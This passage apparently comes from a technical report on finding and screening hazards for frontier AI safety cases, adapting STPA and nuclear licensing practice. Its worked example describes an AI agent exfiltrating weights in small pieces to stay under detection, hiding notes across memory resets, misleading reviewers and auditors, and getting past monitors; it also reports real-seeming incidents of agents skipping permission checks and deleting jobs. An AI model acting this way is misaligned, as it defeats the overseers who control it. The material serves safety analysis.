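| Researcher | Gives the agent a task | The agent's write-up |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects code | The code and the monitor's alerts |
| Monitor | Halts a command | The agent's commands as they run |
| Agent | Starts, changes and stops jobs | Job output and running times |

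Drawing the map can expose problems by itself. The reviewer has to judge whether a copying step is safe without being told which routes are open, and the security engineers who know about the routes never see the agent's code.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in turn and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the monitor's command to halt the agent, these might be:

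| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The monitor does not halt a command that copies weights outside the network |
| The controller gives the command | The monitor halts a job while it is replacing a security setting, which leaves the old one off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor halts the copy after the last file has gone |
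| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The halt expires before a reviewer has read the alert |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. Each entry must state the situation that makes the command unsafe, since designers would not include a command that was always unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. That guarantee is useful, but it covers only the ways a command on the map can be unsafe. If the example company leaves the contractor platform off the map, the analysts can fill in every cell of every table and still have no entry for the platform.

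They also insist that analysts include an unsafe action even when a safeguard already exists. If an aircraft's automatic brakes do nothing on landing, the pilot can brake by hand, but the analysts still record the automatic failure because in the worst case the backup fails too. This rule is especially useful in an AI safety case. Without it, a team could omit the monitor's failures because reviewers check the code first, and the reviewers' failures because the monitor is there.

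**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about. They also ask how the same harm could follow when the controller gives the right command. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the answers into four classes, which makes it easier to see when one is empty. Here is one example of each, for a reviewer who approves code that copies weights outside the network:

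| Class | Scenario for the example agent |
|---|---|
| The controller has correct information but acts unsafely | The code shows an outside address, but the reviewer has 40 jobs waiting and approves it |
| The controller has wrong or missing information | A comment in the code calls the outside computer a backup server |
| The controller acts safely, but the wrong command arrives | The reviewer rejects the code, and a software bug records an approval |
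| The right command arrives, but the process behaves as if it had not | The rejection arrives, but the agent runs the same code inside a job that someone approved last week |

Each class then needs detailed causes, including some in which nothing fails. Thomas reports that on a real project, the engineers who knew the system supplied a set of detailed causes for one class in under 15 minutes.

Generating candidate scenarios can reveal a missing requirement, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, its touchdown sensors picked up the vibration. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Thomas, the sensors and software had worked as specified, and the safety assessment, which relied on fault trees and a variant of FMEA, had overlooked a missing requirement. An analyst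 who considered the scenario "the controller disables the engines while the lander is in the air" would have asked what prevented it.

For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could forge, block or alter the information or the commands. Here the possible adversary is the AI agent itself, which already appears on the map. The reviewer learns what the code does partly from comments the agent wrote, so the second class should include deliberate deception as well as honest mislabelling.

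### STPA on an internal AI agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the closest published exercise to the example. It analyses a system taken from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025), in which an AI company uses an agent for research that involves secret code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so a weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent both check its work. A human auditor inspects suspicious results. Software passes work among the models and the auditor, and resets the agent's memory between tasks.

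Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards. He then concentrated on one hazard, that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. From the many unsafe control actions that followed, he picked four as a cross-section and developed a loss scenario for each:

- The safety team detects an attempt to steal data but delays the shutdown, because the company is under competitive pressure to finish the research.
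- The software tells the agent to erase its memory, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nobody checks.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of code is trustworthy.
- The agent hides notes in files it has permission to edit, and reads them after its memory has gone.

Mylius says the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that addressing such factors would strengthen it. The first and third scenarios are the best argument for the method. Testing the monitors would not reveal that security staff lack the authority to stop a profitable project, or that there is a channel through which the agent or its auditor can influence the other. An analyst who includes managers and auditors in the same diagram as the models has a reason to look for both problems.

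Mylius worked from a description rather than a real company's system, and he left out pre-deployment testing. He also assumed that threat modelling had already supplied the 18 hazards, so his analysis shows how to trace a known hazard to its causes but offers less guidance on finding hazards. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

Two of his four unsafe control actions also don't quite meet the handbook's definition. In the memory case, the software gives the right command, but the agent's memory survives anyway. In the auditor case, the request for an audit is correct, but the answer is wrong. Under the handbook's method, both belong in the final step, as loss scenarios. The candidates are just as good in either step, but two analysts could easily report different numbers of unsafe control actions for the same system.

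Mylius wrote that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He recommends that companies say which method they use, and that those without one run a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat and compare their results with the company's existing list. This would be a better test than his own because it would use a real system and the company could count how many of the results were new.

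### Methods made for AI

The expert discussions that Mylius describes are a form of threat modelling. Typically, specialists choose an actor and a goal, work out the steps the actor would take to reach it, and ask where the AI system would help or could act by itself. Public catalogues of attack techniques can supply some of the steps. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues take "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods, and adapt it into a scenario in which AI writes messages tailored to each victim.

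Threat modelling is good at producing detailed attack scenarios, because specialists know what has worked before. It is less useful for deciding which threats to model. Feakins and colleagues observe that there is no settled view of which hazardous events a frontier AI safety case should identify. They ask whether giving a model the wrong goal counts as a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. If the example company invites only security specialists, all ten of its scenarios may involve thieves, and it may miss the harm an agent could cause by rushing to finish a task.

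Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework to give broader coverage. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods behind the nuclear studies, and organise the search around four "aspects" of an AI system:

- its capabilities
- its knowledge of specific fields, such as biology or computer security
- its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act
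- the parts of society or the natural world that it could affect

Each aspect is divided further, down to individual hazards, for five levels in all. The top levels are meant to cover everything, but the bottom level only gives examples, so assessors must add hazards that fit their own system. The categories overlap on purpose, because real risks are connected and often don't fit neatly into one.

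Three exercises help assessors fill in the lower levels. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system and hold the rest fixed. For the example agent, they might suppose that it gets every permission a researcher could accidentally grant but no new skills, in which case the theft looks easy.

Competence–incompetence analysis separates harm a system causes by succeeding at something unwanted from harm it causes by failing at something wanted. The example theft involves both, because the agent was skilled enough to find an open route but did not recognise that the rented computer was insecure. A team that tested only for dangerous skills, or only for errors, would miss one of these causes. The third exercise is to look for interactions between aspects, such as a harmless skill that becomes dangerous when the agent gains access to the internet.

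Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this breadth may mean less detail on each pathway. They prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also criticise safety cases for encouraging developers to define a narrow setting in which the argument works. A sensible compromise for the example company is to use their categories to find neglected areas, and then analyse those areas with STPA or a fault tree.

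Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, try to cover everything by logic. Their subject is harm from AI on the scale of a whole society, and they classify it by who is accountable. The analyst answers these questions in order and stops at the first "no":

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
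| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the harm is Type 6, weaponisation by a state. Each question has only two answers, so every harm falls under one of the types. Critch and Russell compare this to a fault tree whose branches cover all the possibilities. They also point out that being exhaustive doesn't make a taxonomy useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive, but we would learn nothing from it.

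Their own taxonomy is more useful than that, chiefly because of Type 1. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and US shares lost more than $1 trillion in value within minutes. A developer that studies only its own system could easily miss such a case. For the example company, Type 1 leads to a new candidate scenario, in which the firm that owns the rented computer has its own agent that makes idle files public to speed up transfers. The two agents together expose the weights, though neither would have done so alone.

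The tree gives less help with the details of the other types. If the stolen weights led to harm across society, the theft could be Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company had expected of its model. That distinction matters to someone deciding whom to hold responsible, but an engineer trying to prevent the theft needs to know about the open route and the mistaken reviewer, which the classification leaves out.

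### How much the methods find

Many studies have compared STPA with older methods, but their numbers need careful reading. In one study, engineers analysing an aircraft's stall-warning system found eight failure conditions by listing how each function could fail, and 12 minimal cut sets by using fault trees. They then used STPA and found 31 unsafe control actions, including nine critical hazards that the first two methods had missed.

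The nine new hazards are better evidence for comparing STPA with the fault trees than the total counts are. STPA's total is more than twice as large, but it is a total of unsafe control actions rather than cut sets. One cut set combines several events, while one faulty command can produce several unsafe control actions.

Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the traditional methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Thomas lists 14 applications of his procedure for building scenarios, from spacecraft to driver-assistance software, and says that each revealed critical scenarios people had overlooked. But both authors developed the methods they are judging, and almost any second look at a complicated system will find something the first one missed. A fair test would give another team the same amount of time to repeat the older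 method.

Sulaman and colleagues, who invented neither method, reached a different conclusion. They compared their FMEA of the collision avoidance system with an STPA of the same system that Sulaman and others had published in 2014, and found that the two methods delivered similar results. This comparison also has a weakness, since knowledge from the first analysis may have helped with the second, but it is still a good reason to doubt that STPA is always better than FMEA.

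Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months and found several defects. Fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a modest effort for a large company, although past incidents are easier to recognise in an analysis than future ones.

Language models could reduce the work further. Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it breaks the analysis into small tasks and leaves a record, so people can check each step. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using models to suggest hazards, with people selecting from the results. Neither proposal tests how well models do this. Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that people should treat using language models for a related task, writing safety arguments, as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius thinks newer reasoning models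 may soon be more reliable.

A model can probably fill in a table of unsafe control actions faster than any team, which helps most when the team is short of time and its map of the system is right. If the map leaves something out, the model will fill in the wrong table just as fluently. A company should also be careful about asking a model to list the ways a copy of itself might cause harm, because if it distrusts the agent enough to need a safety case, it has the same reason to distrust the agent's list.

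### What each method needs and tends to miss

There is stronger evidence that different methods find different scenarios than that any one method finds the most. The example company should therefore combine methods with different starting points. It could use STPA for the whole system of people and software, then a fault tree for the theft of weights, which is its worst loss. It could also spend an afternoon applying guide words to the agent's ten most common actions, which would add some everyday mistakes. When two methods produce the same scenario, the company can merge the entries and record that both methods found it. This record will later help it estimate how many scenarios neither method found.

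| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One defined loss and a good understanding of how the system works | Causes nobody thinks to draw, especially shared ones |
| Master logic diagram | A defined loss and the places where it could begin | What happens after the scenario starts |
| FMEA | A list of parts and their functions | Combinations of failures, and accidents in which every part works |
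| HAZOP | A description of what each function should do, and a mixed team | Actions that nobody specified |
| STPA | Agreed losses and a map of commands and information | Anyone or anything missing from the map |
| Expert threat modelling | Specialists who know the field and its attackers | Ordinary mistakes, and threats outside the specialists' fields |
| Framework of Wisakanto and colleagues | Knowledge of the system's skills, access and surroundings | Detail about any one pathway |
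| Taxonomy of Critch and Russell | Knowledge of who built the system and what they expected | The order of events, and the safeguards that could interrupt it |

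## Reducing the candidates to a finite list

After merging duplicates, the example company has 20 candidates in its hazard log, and a real company might have hundreds. Nuclear engineers shorten such a log with three operations:

- **Grouping** puts together scenarios that call on the same safeguards.
- **Bounding** means choosing one scenario to analyse in place of each group, because it is at least as severe as every other member.
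- **Screening** drops scenarios from detailed analysis by a stated rule.

Grouped scenarios stay in the analysis by proxy, but screened ones leave it altogether, so screening needs the strongest reasons.

### Grouping and bounding

Scenarios belong in the same group only if the same safeguards apply to them, in the same condition. The example agent could try to copy weights from the research network or from the test environment. The loss is the same, but the attempts need separate groups because no reviewer or monitor operates in the test environment. Using the analysis of the research network for both would wrongly count those two safeguards in the test environment.

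Different causes can belong to the same group, however. A hurried reviewer might approve harmful code, or a software bug might record a rejection as an approval. Either way, the code runs and the company has to rely on isolation and the monitor. NDA's *Geological Disposal GOSA Volume 3 Accident Safety Assessment* describes the same step for a planned British nuclear waste disposal site. The planners grouped faults that required the same function from the design, which reduced a long list to a representative set.

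Reactor designers call the starting faults on their final list "postulated initiating events" because they assume that each one happens and then work out how the plant responds. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), such an event is generally a bounding one that covers several kinds of failure, and it need not be realistic. *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lets designers combine several starting events, or exaggerate their consequences, to cover a whole group. The example company can do the same by writing one scenario in which code without a valid approval copies the weights, whatever went wrong with the approval.

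### When a bounding scenario fails to bound

A mild event that nobody notices can do more harm than the most dramatic event in its group, so the most dramatic one may be the wrong choice. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes between obvious and hidden faults in its guidance on radiation doses. An operator may assume that workers leave after a reasonable time if a fault is obvious, allowing for delays such as a blocked exit, but may have to assume that they stay for a whole shift if it is hidden. Suppose one leak gives a worker 10 units of radiation a minute but sets off an alarm, and the worker leaves after five minutes with a dose of 50 units. A leak a tenth as strong that goes unnoticed for eight hours gives a dose of 480 units.

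The theft of weights has a similar variant, which is slower than an overnight copy but harder to detect. If the agent copies everything in one night, the security engineers may see a spike in their connection logs and close the route before the last file has gone. If it sends 0.1% of the weights with each experiment, there is no spike, and at 1,000 experiments a month it takes the whole model in a month.

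To catch such cases, the company can ask, for each safeguard, which member of the group is most likely to get past it. If the answers differ, the group needs more than one bounding scenario, which the NRC allows.

A bounding scenario can also obscure what else has failed. The IAEA warns that when one event stands for many kinds of failure, analysts may have difficulty listing all the ordinary equipment affected, so they should be extremely cautious about relying on that equipment. At the example company, a hurried reviewer leaves the monitor's alerts working, but a crash of the approval software might also disable the alerts.

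### Frequency bands for new reactors

The standard list of accidents for conventional American reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, doesn't fit reactors cooled by gas or molten salt, which have little operating history. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, therefore wrote *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), usually called NEI 18-04, which gives a method for choosing the events from scratch.

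Designers first draw up a provisional list using judgement and methods such as FMEA and HAZOP. They then build a probabilistic risk assessment, which follows each starting event through the successes and failures of the plant's equipment. They group similar sequences into families, add up the frequencies within each family, and assign the family to a band. They repeat these steps as the design develops, until the list stops changing.

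| Band | Frequency per plant per year | Target for the dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences | 1 in 100 or more | Up to 1 rem |
| Design basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 rem for the most frequent, rising to 25 for the rarest |
| Beyond design basis events | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem for the most frequent, rising to 750 for the rarest |

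One rem is roughly what a person receives from natural background radiation in three years. The target dose rises as events become rarer, but more slowly than the frequency falls. Dose times frequency is 0.01 rem a year at the top of the middle band and less than 0.0004 at the bottom of the table. The method is therefore stricter about rare disasters than a simple "probability times consequence" rule. NEI uses these targets to show which events deserve attention, not as a pass mark.

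If the plausible range of an event's frequency crosses the boundary between two bands, designers evaluate the event under both. The example theft, at 0.006 a year, would be a design basis event. But isolation might be ten times as likely to fail as the company thinks, which would raise the rate to 0.06 a year and put the theft in the top band. The company would therefore have to evaluate the theft under both bands.

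Designers also keep sequences rarer than 1 in 2 million in their results, to check for "cliff edges", where a small change in the plant has a dramatic effect. The regulator, the NRC, endorsed a later revision of the method in its *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) and added that applicants should not treat that figure as "a hard-and-fast cutoff".

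In Britain, by contrast, ONR lets an operator leave a fault out of the design basis if it starts less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards the figure is once in 10,000 years. That figure helps only if the operator knows how severe such an event would be, and the tsunami that struck Fukushima in 2011 was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. ONR is revising the principles behind these figures, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is out for consultation.

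The main difference is that NEI's frequency bands apply to whole sequences, after the plant's equipment has responded, whereas ONR's cut-off applies to the starting fault. The example theft happens 0.006 times a year by NEI's measure, but ONR's cut-off would apply to the agent's harmful attempts, which start 12 times a year. ONR's approach suits AI better because nobody can drop the theft from the list by overstating the monitor's reliability.

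### How small risks add up

Suppose a safety case promises no more than one serious loss in 1,000 years, and the developer drops every scenario it expects less than once in 100,000 years. Each dropped scenario is at least 100 times rarer than the target. But if the developer drops 200 of them, together they could contribute as much as:

200 × 1/100,000 = 1/500 a year

That is twice the target, even without counting the scenarios still on the list. The true total may be much lower, since many of the 200 will be well below the cut-off. But the estimates can also be wrong in the same direction. If all 200 are based on the assumption that network isolation is ten times better than it is, the total could be as high as 1 in 50.

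The remedy is to set a single allowance for all the dropped scenarios together. If the allowance is 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the target, and the developer expects to drop 200 scenarios, the cut-off for each should be 1 in 2 million a year. This happens to be the bottom of NEI's lowest band.

A risk can fall below any cut-off if it is split into enough scenarios. With a cut-off of 0.001 a year, the example theft stays on the list at 0.006. If an analyst divides it into ten scenarios by destination, such as a rented computer, a file-sharing site or a contractor's laptop, each might come to 0.0006 and all ten would drop out. This can happen unintentionally, because a more detailed analysis naturally produces more scenarios, each less likely. NEI's rule of adding up each family before assigning it to a band prevents this if the families are broad enough. NEI also sets limits for all the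 listed events together. For example, the average risk of early death for people within a mile of the site must not exceed 1 in 2 million a year.

### Why frequency cut-offs are hard to apply to AI

No reactor has been observed for 100,000 years either, so engineers reach such figures by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, many of which have long service records. Even then, ONR expects a claim of about 1 in 100,000 a year to involve significant uncertainties or limited data.

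An AI developer has much less evidence. Suppose the example agent completes 6,000 experiments in six months without copying any weights. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened is three divided by the number of trials, which here is 1 in 2,000 experiments, or six thefts a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000 a year by observation alone, the company would have to run the agent at the same pace for 300,000 years without a theft.

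The record also goes out of date quickly, because the company may retrain the agent, give it a new tool or run ten times as many experiments. An agent may also look for a flaw that a pump would meet only by chance, so escapes may not be rare even if gaps in the network are.

Frequency cut-offs still make sense for ordinary equipment around the model, such as network switches. ONR suggests that inspectors may do better to judge a fault by its consequences when its frequency remains very uncertain.

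### Other ways of screening

An analyst could instead filter the candidates by **severity**, but the severity rating depends on whether the analyst assumes that the safeguards work. In the earlier FMEA table, an open route, a skipped review and a mistaken monitor each had only a "small" effect. A rule that dropped small effects would remove all three rows, and the theft would be left out too.

ONR avoids this by judging "unmitigated" consequences, meaning what would happen if the active safety measures did nothing. Operators may count passive features such as thick concrete walls, if the fault leaves them intact. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent might be a computer with no network connection. Monitoring the AI would not qualify, because it is an active measure. ONR is also wary of operators who dismiss a frequent, serious fault because the plant has several minor safeguards. It is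 hard to show that these are reliable enough and won't fail together.

**Capability thresholds** can lead a developer to drop a scenario wrongly if the tests fail to bring out what the model can do. A small upgrade can also invalidate a decision that was correct when it was made, which is the AI version of a cliff edge. For example, an agent that nearly always fails to find a way out of the network may need only a better search tool to succeed. The developer should record how far the model fell short and reconsider the scenario whenever the model or its tools change.

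Anthropic chose the threats in its February report by **expert priority**. Ranking is a good way to decide where to start, but it doesn't show that the threats below the cutoff are small. The fifth threat may be almost as bad as the fourth, and the list may stop at four only because staff ran out of time. Splitting a threat into several scenarios can also distort the ranking, since ten routes to the same theft may each rank below one vivid scenario that is less likely than all ten combined. Experts should therefore rank whole families of scenarios first. A developer should also explain any change between editions, such as Anthropic's removal of a pathway from its misalignment list after 2025.

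**Plausibility** is the oldest and least reliable test. In the late 1940s, the physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee that reviewed American reactor plans. According to the NRC, the committee asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The committee then tried to think of a worse accident that was still plausible, and if it succeeded, it judged the planner's analysis inadequate. In 1959 Clifford Beck, of the regulatory staff, wrote that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident, although he thought searching for such accidents often made plants safer.

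Teller's committee used plausibility to add accidents to the analysis. Using it to remove them is more dangerous, since a scenario may seem implausible only because nobody on the team knows how it would happen. A team that dropped "our agents hack another company" as implausible in June 2026 would have had to restore it in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

For the worst accidents, nuclear practice is stricter than any of these tests. The IAEA says designers must "practically eliminate" sequences that would lead to an early or large release of radioactivity, which means showing that each one is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023) adds that meeting a general probability cut-off is not enough by itself. The same standard would be sensible for an AI developer's worst losses. The example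 company should not drop the theft of its weights from its list because of a calculated rate alone, however low.

### The short list and the record of removals

The NRC expects designers to keep a permanent record of their reasons for grouping events and for screening any out. Designers may screen out a starting event if they give a technical basis that accounts for uncertainty. But once they have worked out a full sequence, they must assign it to a category and may not eliminate it.

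After finishing the list, they compare it with the lists for similar plants and justify any differences. The NRC wants this comparison to come last because people who start from an existing list tend to ask which entries apply and overlook what is missing. The example company could compare its list with other AI developers' published lists in the same way.

Its 20 candidates come down to six. Another eight remain as causes or milder versions of those six:

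| Scenario kept | Safeguards it calls on | Candidates it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Code without a valid approval copies the weights out in one night | Safety training, review, isolation, monitor | A reviewer approves in a hurry; a comment calls the outside computer a backup; a bug records an approval; the agent reuses last week's approval; another firm's agent makes the copied files public |
| The agent sends the weights out in small pieces over a month | Safety training, review, isolation, monitor | The agent leaves itself notes between experiments, which it could use to keep track of the pieces |
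| The agent gets out of the test environment and damages another company's systems | Isolation | None |
| The agent quietly corrupts the data for a large training run | Safety training, review, monitor | The agent stops a large run, which staff would notice at once |
| A contractor follows the agent's dangerous advice and suffers a serious injury | Safety training | None |
| A thief takes over the agent's account and copies the weights | Review, isolation, monitor | The agent copies data without its access restrictions, which gives a thief a way in |

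The company screens out the other six. For each, it records the rule, the reason and what would bring the scenario back:

| Scenario removed | Rule and reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes another team's results | Severity: a $100,000 loss, when the boundary is $1 million | The agent gains the ability to delete ten teams' results at once |
| An experiment runs on old data | Severity: a day of wasted computing | Someone starts using the agent's results to approve releases |
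| A foreign intelligence service steals the weights | Boundary: the company has accepted this risk | The company widens the boundary |
| A thief downloads the weights from the contractor platform | Impossibility: the platform holds no weights | Any plan to store the model there |
| The agent reconstructs another team's model by questioning it | Capability: the agent failed in all 500 trials, with safeguards off | A new model or tool |
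| A faulty network switch passes traffic it should block | Frequency: 1 in 100,000 a year, from service records | A different type of switch, or one such fault |

None of these reasons depends on the monitor or the reviewer working correctly. If the company has set a total allowance of 1 in 10,000 a year for all the scenarios it excludes because they are rare, the faulty switch uses up a tenth of it.

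The capability entry is the weakest because, by the rule of thumb used earlier, 500 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6% per attempt, and an agent that runs 12,000 experiments a year has many chances to try. The company should retest it first, and put it back on the list if the agent succeeds even once.

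## Listing the ways safeguards themselves fail

Every scenario on the example company's short list depends on at least one safeguard, and the estimates assume that the safeguards are running and work as intended. If a list names only what a model or a user might do, nobody has to examine that assumption. For example, the company can count the monitor as making a theft less likely without considering what happens when the monitor is off.

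Listing safeguard failures separately makes the analyst ask that question. It also helps because each of the company's four safeguards appears in four of its six scenarios, so one fault can make four estimates wrong. An analyst who records an open network route only under the theft of weights may forget it when looking at escapes from the test environment. The company can also look for an open route today, whether or not the agent ever tries to use one.

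### What can go wrong with a safeguard

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| An adversary defeats it | The agent persuades a reviewer that harmful code is safe |
| It is missing from a surface | The monitor does not run on the contractor platform |
| Someone switches it off or sets it up wrongly | An engineer leaves a network route open |
| It weakens over time | The agent's code gets longer, and reviewers read less of it |
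| It works, but nobody responds | The monitor raises an alert on Friday night, and a reviewer reads it on Monday |
| Its design rests on a false assumption | The monitor's designers expected a theft to be quick, and this one takes a month |
| It causes harm itself | The monitor halts a job halfway through a security update |

Some failures fit two rows, and it doesn't matter much which one the analyst picks, because the rows are meant to prompt questions, as guide words do in a HAZOP.

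Only the failure in the first row requires an attacker. Red-teaming, in which people attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses, reveals little about the other failures, since a filter can withstand months of expert attacks and still not be running on half the company's traffic. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures include examples of most of these other failures.

A gap in monitoring can remove both a protection and the evidence of what happened. As rud.is recounts, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and these weren't monitored either. Anthropic found out when one of these further agents deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring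 record to check.

A safeguard can also weaken because the model it monitors changes, even if the safeguard itself stays the same. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, which helps only while that reasoning is candid. According to Mowshowitz, training errors let the written reasoning influence Mythos Preview's rewards in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic believes the errors substantially damaged its ability to monitor that model.

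Real alarms can be filtered out before a person sees them. Anthropic's staff review about 50 cases a week, far fewer than its monitors flag, so a second stage removes the alarms that are likely false. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also discarded most of the true ones. Some filtering is unavoidable at that volume, but a safety case that included only the first stage's detection rate would overstate the protection.

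The attacks on real systems during cyber exercises show how a safeguard can rest on a false assumption. Training a model not to attack real systems protects them only if the model can tell that they are real. In one incident, according to Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if the environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

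Harm from a safeguard is usually less dramatic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development because it handed requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic deliberately accepted this restriction because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The harm to legitimate research still belongs on the list, partly because it creates pressure for exemptions. Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers access, and a filter can't stop misuse by users who are exempt from it.

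### Five questions about each safeguard

The analyst can fill in the entries by asking the same questions about every safeguard:

1. What is it for?
2. When does the company rely on it?
3. How could it fail?
4. How would anyone notice?
5. What does it share with the other safeguards?

The second question is easy to skip because people tend to judge a safeguard by how well it works once it starts. Two of the unsafe actions Mylius lists are that the software never asks the human auditor to check a suspicious result, and that it asks only after the suspicious code has run. Even a perfect auditor would make no difference in either case.

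Suppose the example agent's monitor is a smaller model trained on much of the same data as the agent, and that it receives the agent's commands over the company's research network.

| Safeguard | Purpose | When the company relies on it | How it could fail | How anyone would notice | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes harmful attempts rare | In every task | A later round of training weakens it | Reviewers reject more code; the agent does worse when testers repeat old tests | Training data, with the monitor |
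| Human review | Stops harmful code before it runs | Before every experiment | A reviewer hurries; a bug records a rejection as an approval | Harmful code that testers planted gets through | Staff, with the monitor, because reviewers also answer its alerts |
| Network isolation | Blocks connections to the internet | When code tries to connect to an outside computer | An engineer leaves a route open | A test connection succeeds | Network settings, with the monitor |
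| Monitor | Halts harmful commands | Whenever the agent runs a command | It stops running; it misjudges a command; nobody answers its alert | A harmful command that testers planted causes no alert | Something with each of the other three |

The last column shows that the monitor is less independent than it looks. A bad change to the network settings could open a route and also cut the monitor off from the agent's commands. If half the reviewers were ill for a week, both the review and the response to alerts would be weaker.

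Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. In all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, the two layers tended to fail on the same attacks. Almost all of this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers may have failed together because some attacks were harder to stop, rather than because the layers shared a weakness. Either way, multiplying the layers' failure rates in a safety case would underestimate the chance that an attack gets past all of them.

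This kind of evidence is scarcest for the best safeguards, so a company may know least about shared failures in the ones it trusts most. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one guard model blocked 96% of the attacked prompts on a weakly protected target, which left too few failures to compare with those of the other defences. The company can still fill in the last column from what it knows about how it built and staffs its safeguards.

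### An event tree for the theft

An event tree starts with one event and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. It uses the answers in the table, arranged in the order an attempt would reach the safeguards.

Suppose that the example monitor's halt expires after an hour unless a reviewer confirms it, and that reviewers answer nine alerts in ten within the hour. The numbers are times per year:

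- The agent submits code that copies weights to an outside computer: 12
  - The reviewer rejects it: 6. The attempt ends.
  - The reviewer approves it: 6
    - Isolation blocks the connection: 5.94. The attempt ends.
    - A route is open, and the copying starts: 0.06
      - The monitor misses it: 0.006. The weights get out.
      - The monitor halts it: 0.054
        - A reviewer answers the alert in time: 0.0486. The attempt ends.
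        - Nobody answers, the halt expires and the copying resumes: 0.0054. The weights get out.

The two branches that end in theft add up to 0.0114 thefts a year, or about one every 88 years. The earlier estimate of 0.006 counted only thefts that the monitor misses. Thefts that follow unanswered alerts nearly double it, even though the monitor worked correctly in those cases. A simple fix is to make the halt last until someone answers, which removes the last branch and returns the estimate to 0.006.

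The harmless endings also show that reviews are missing things. Nearly six times a year, isolation blocks code that a reviewer should have rejected. The company can learn of these cases from its connection logs, but if nobody reads them, it might not notice a problem until the theft happens.

Each number in the tree has to describe how the safeguard performs on the cases that reach it. For example, the monitor's miss rate should be measured on harmful code that a reviewer has already missed, which is probably harder to recognise than harmful code in general.

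### A safety case built on measured safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might measure rates like those in the event tree when the adversary is a person. Its hypothetical developer sells access to an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't use an inability argument and has to rest the case on its safeguards: training the assistant to refuse, identity checks, filters on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily repairs.

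The threat model covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. This narrow scope makes the problem manageable, but the result applies only to such people. The developer relies on expert judgement to claim that the assistant adds no serious risk by any other pathway.

To measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what someone misusing the assistant would need. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. This shows how long it takes to get harmful help, instead of giving a pass or fail. Real bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty,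 which a separate team sets. Testers earn more the more they damage the developer's safety case, and they hold no shares in the company.

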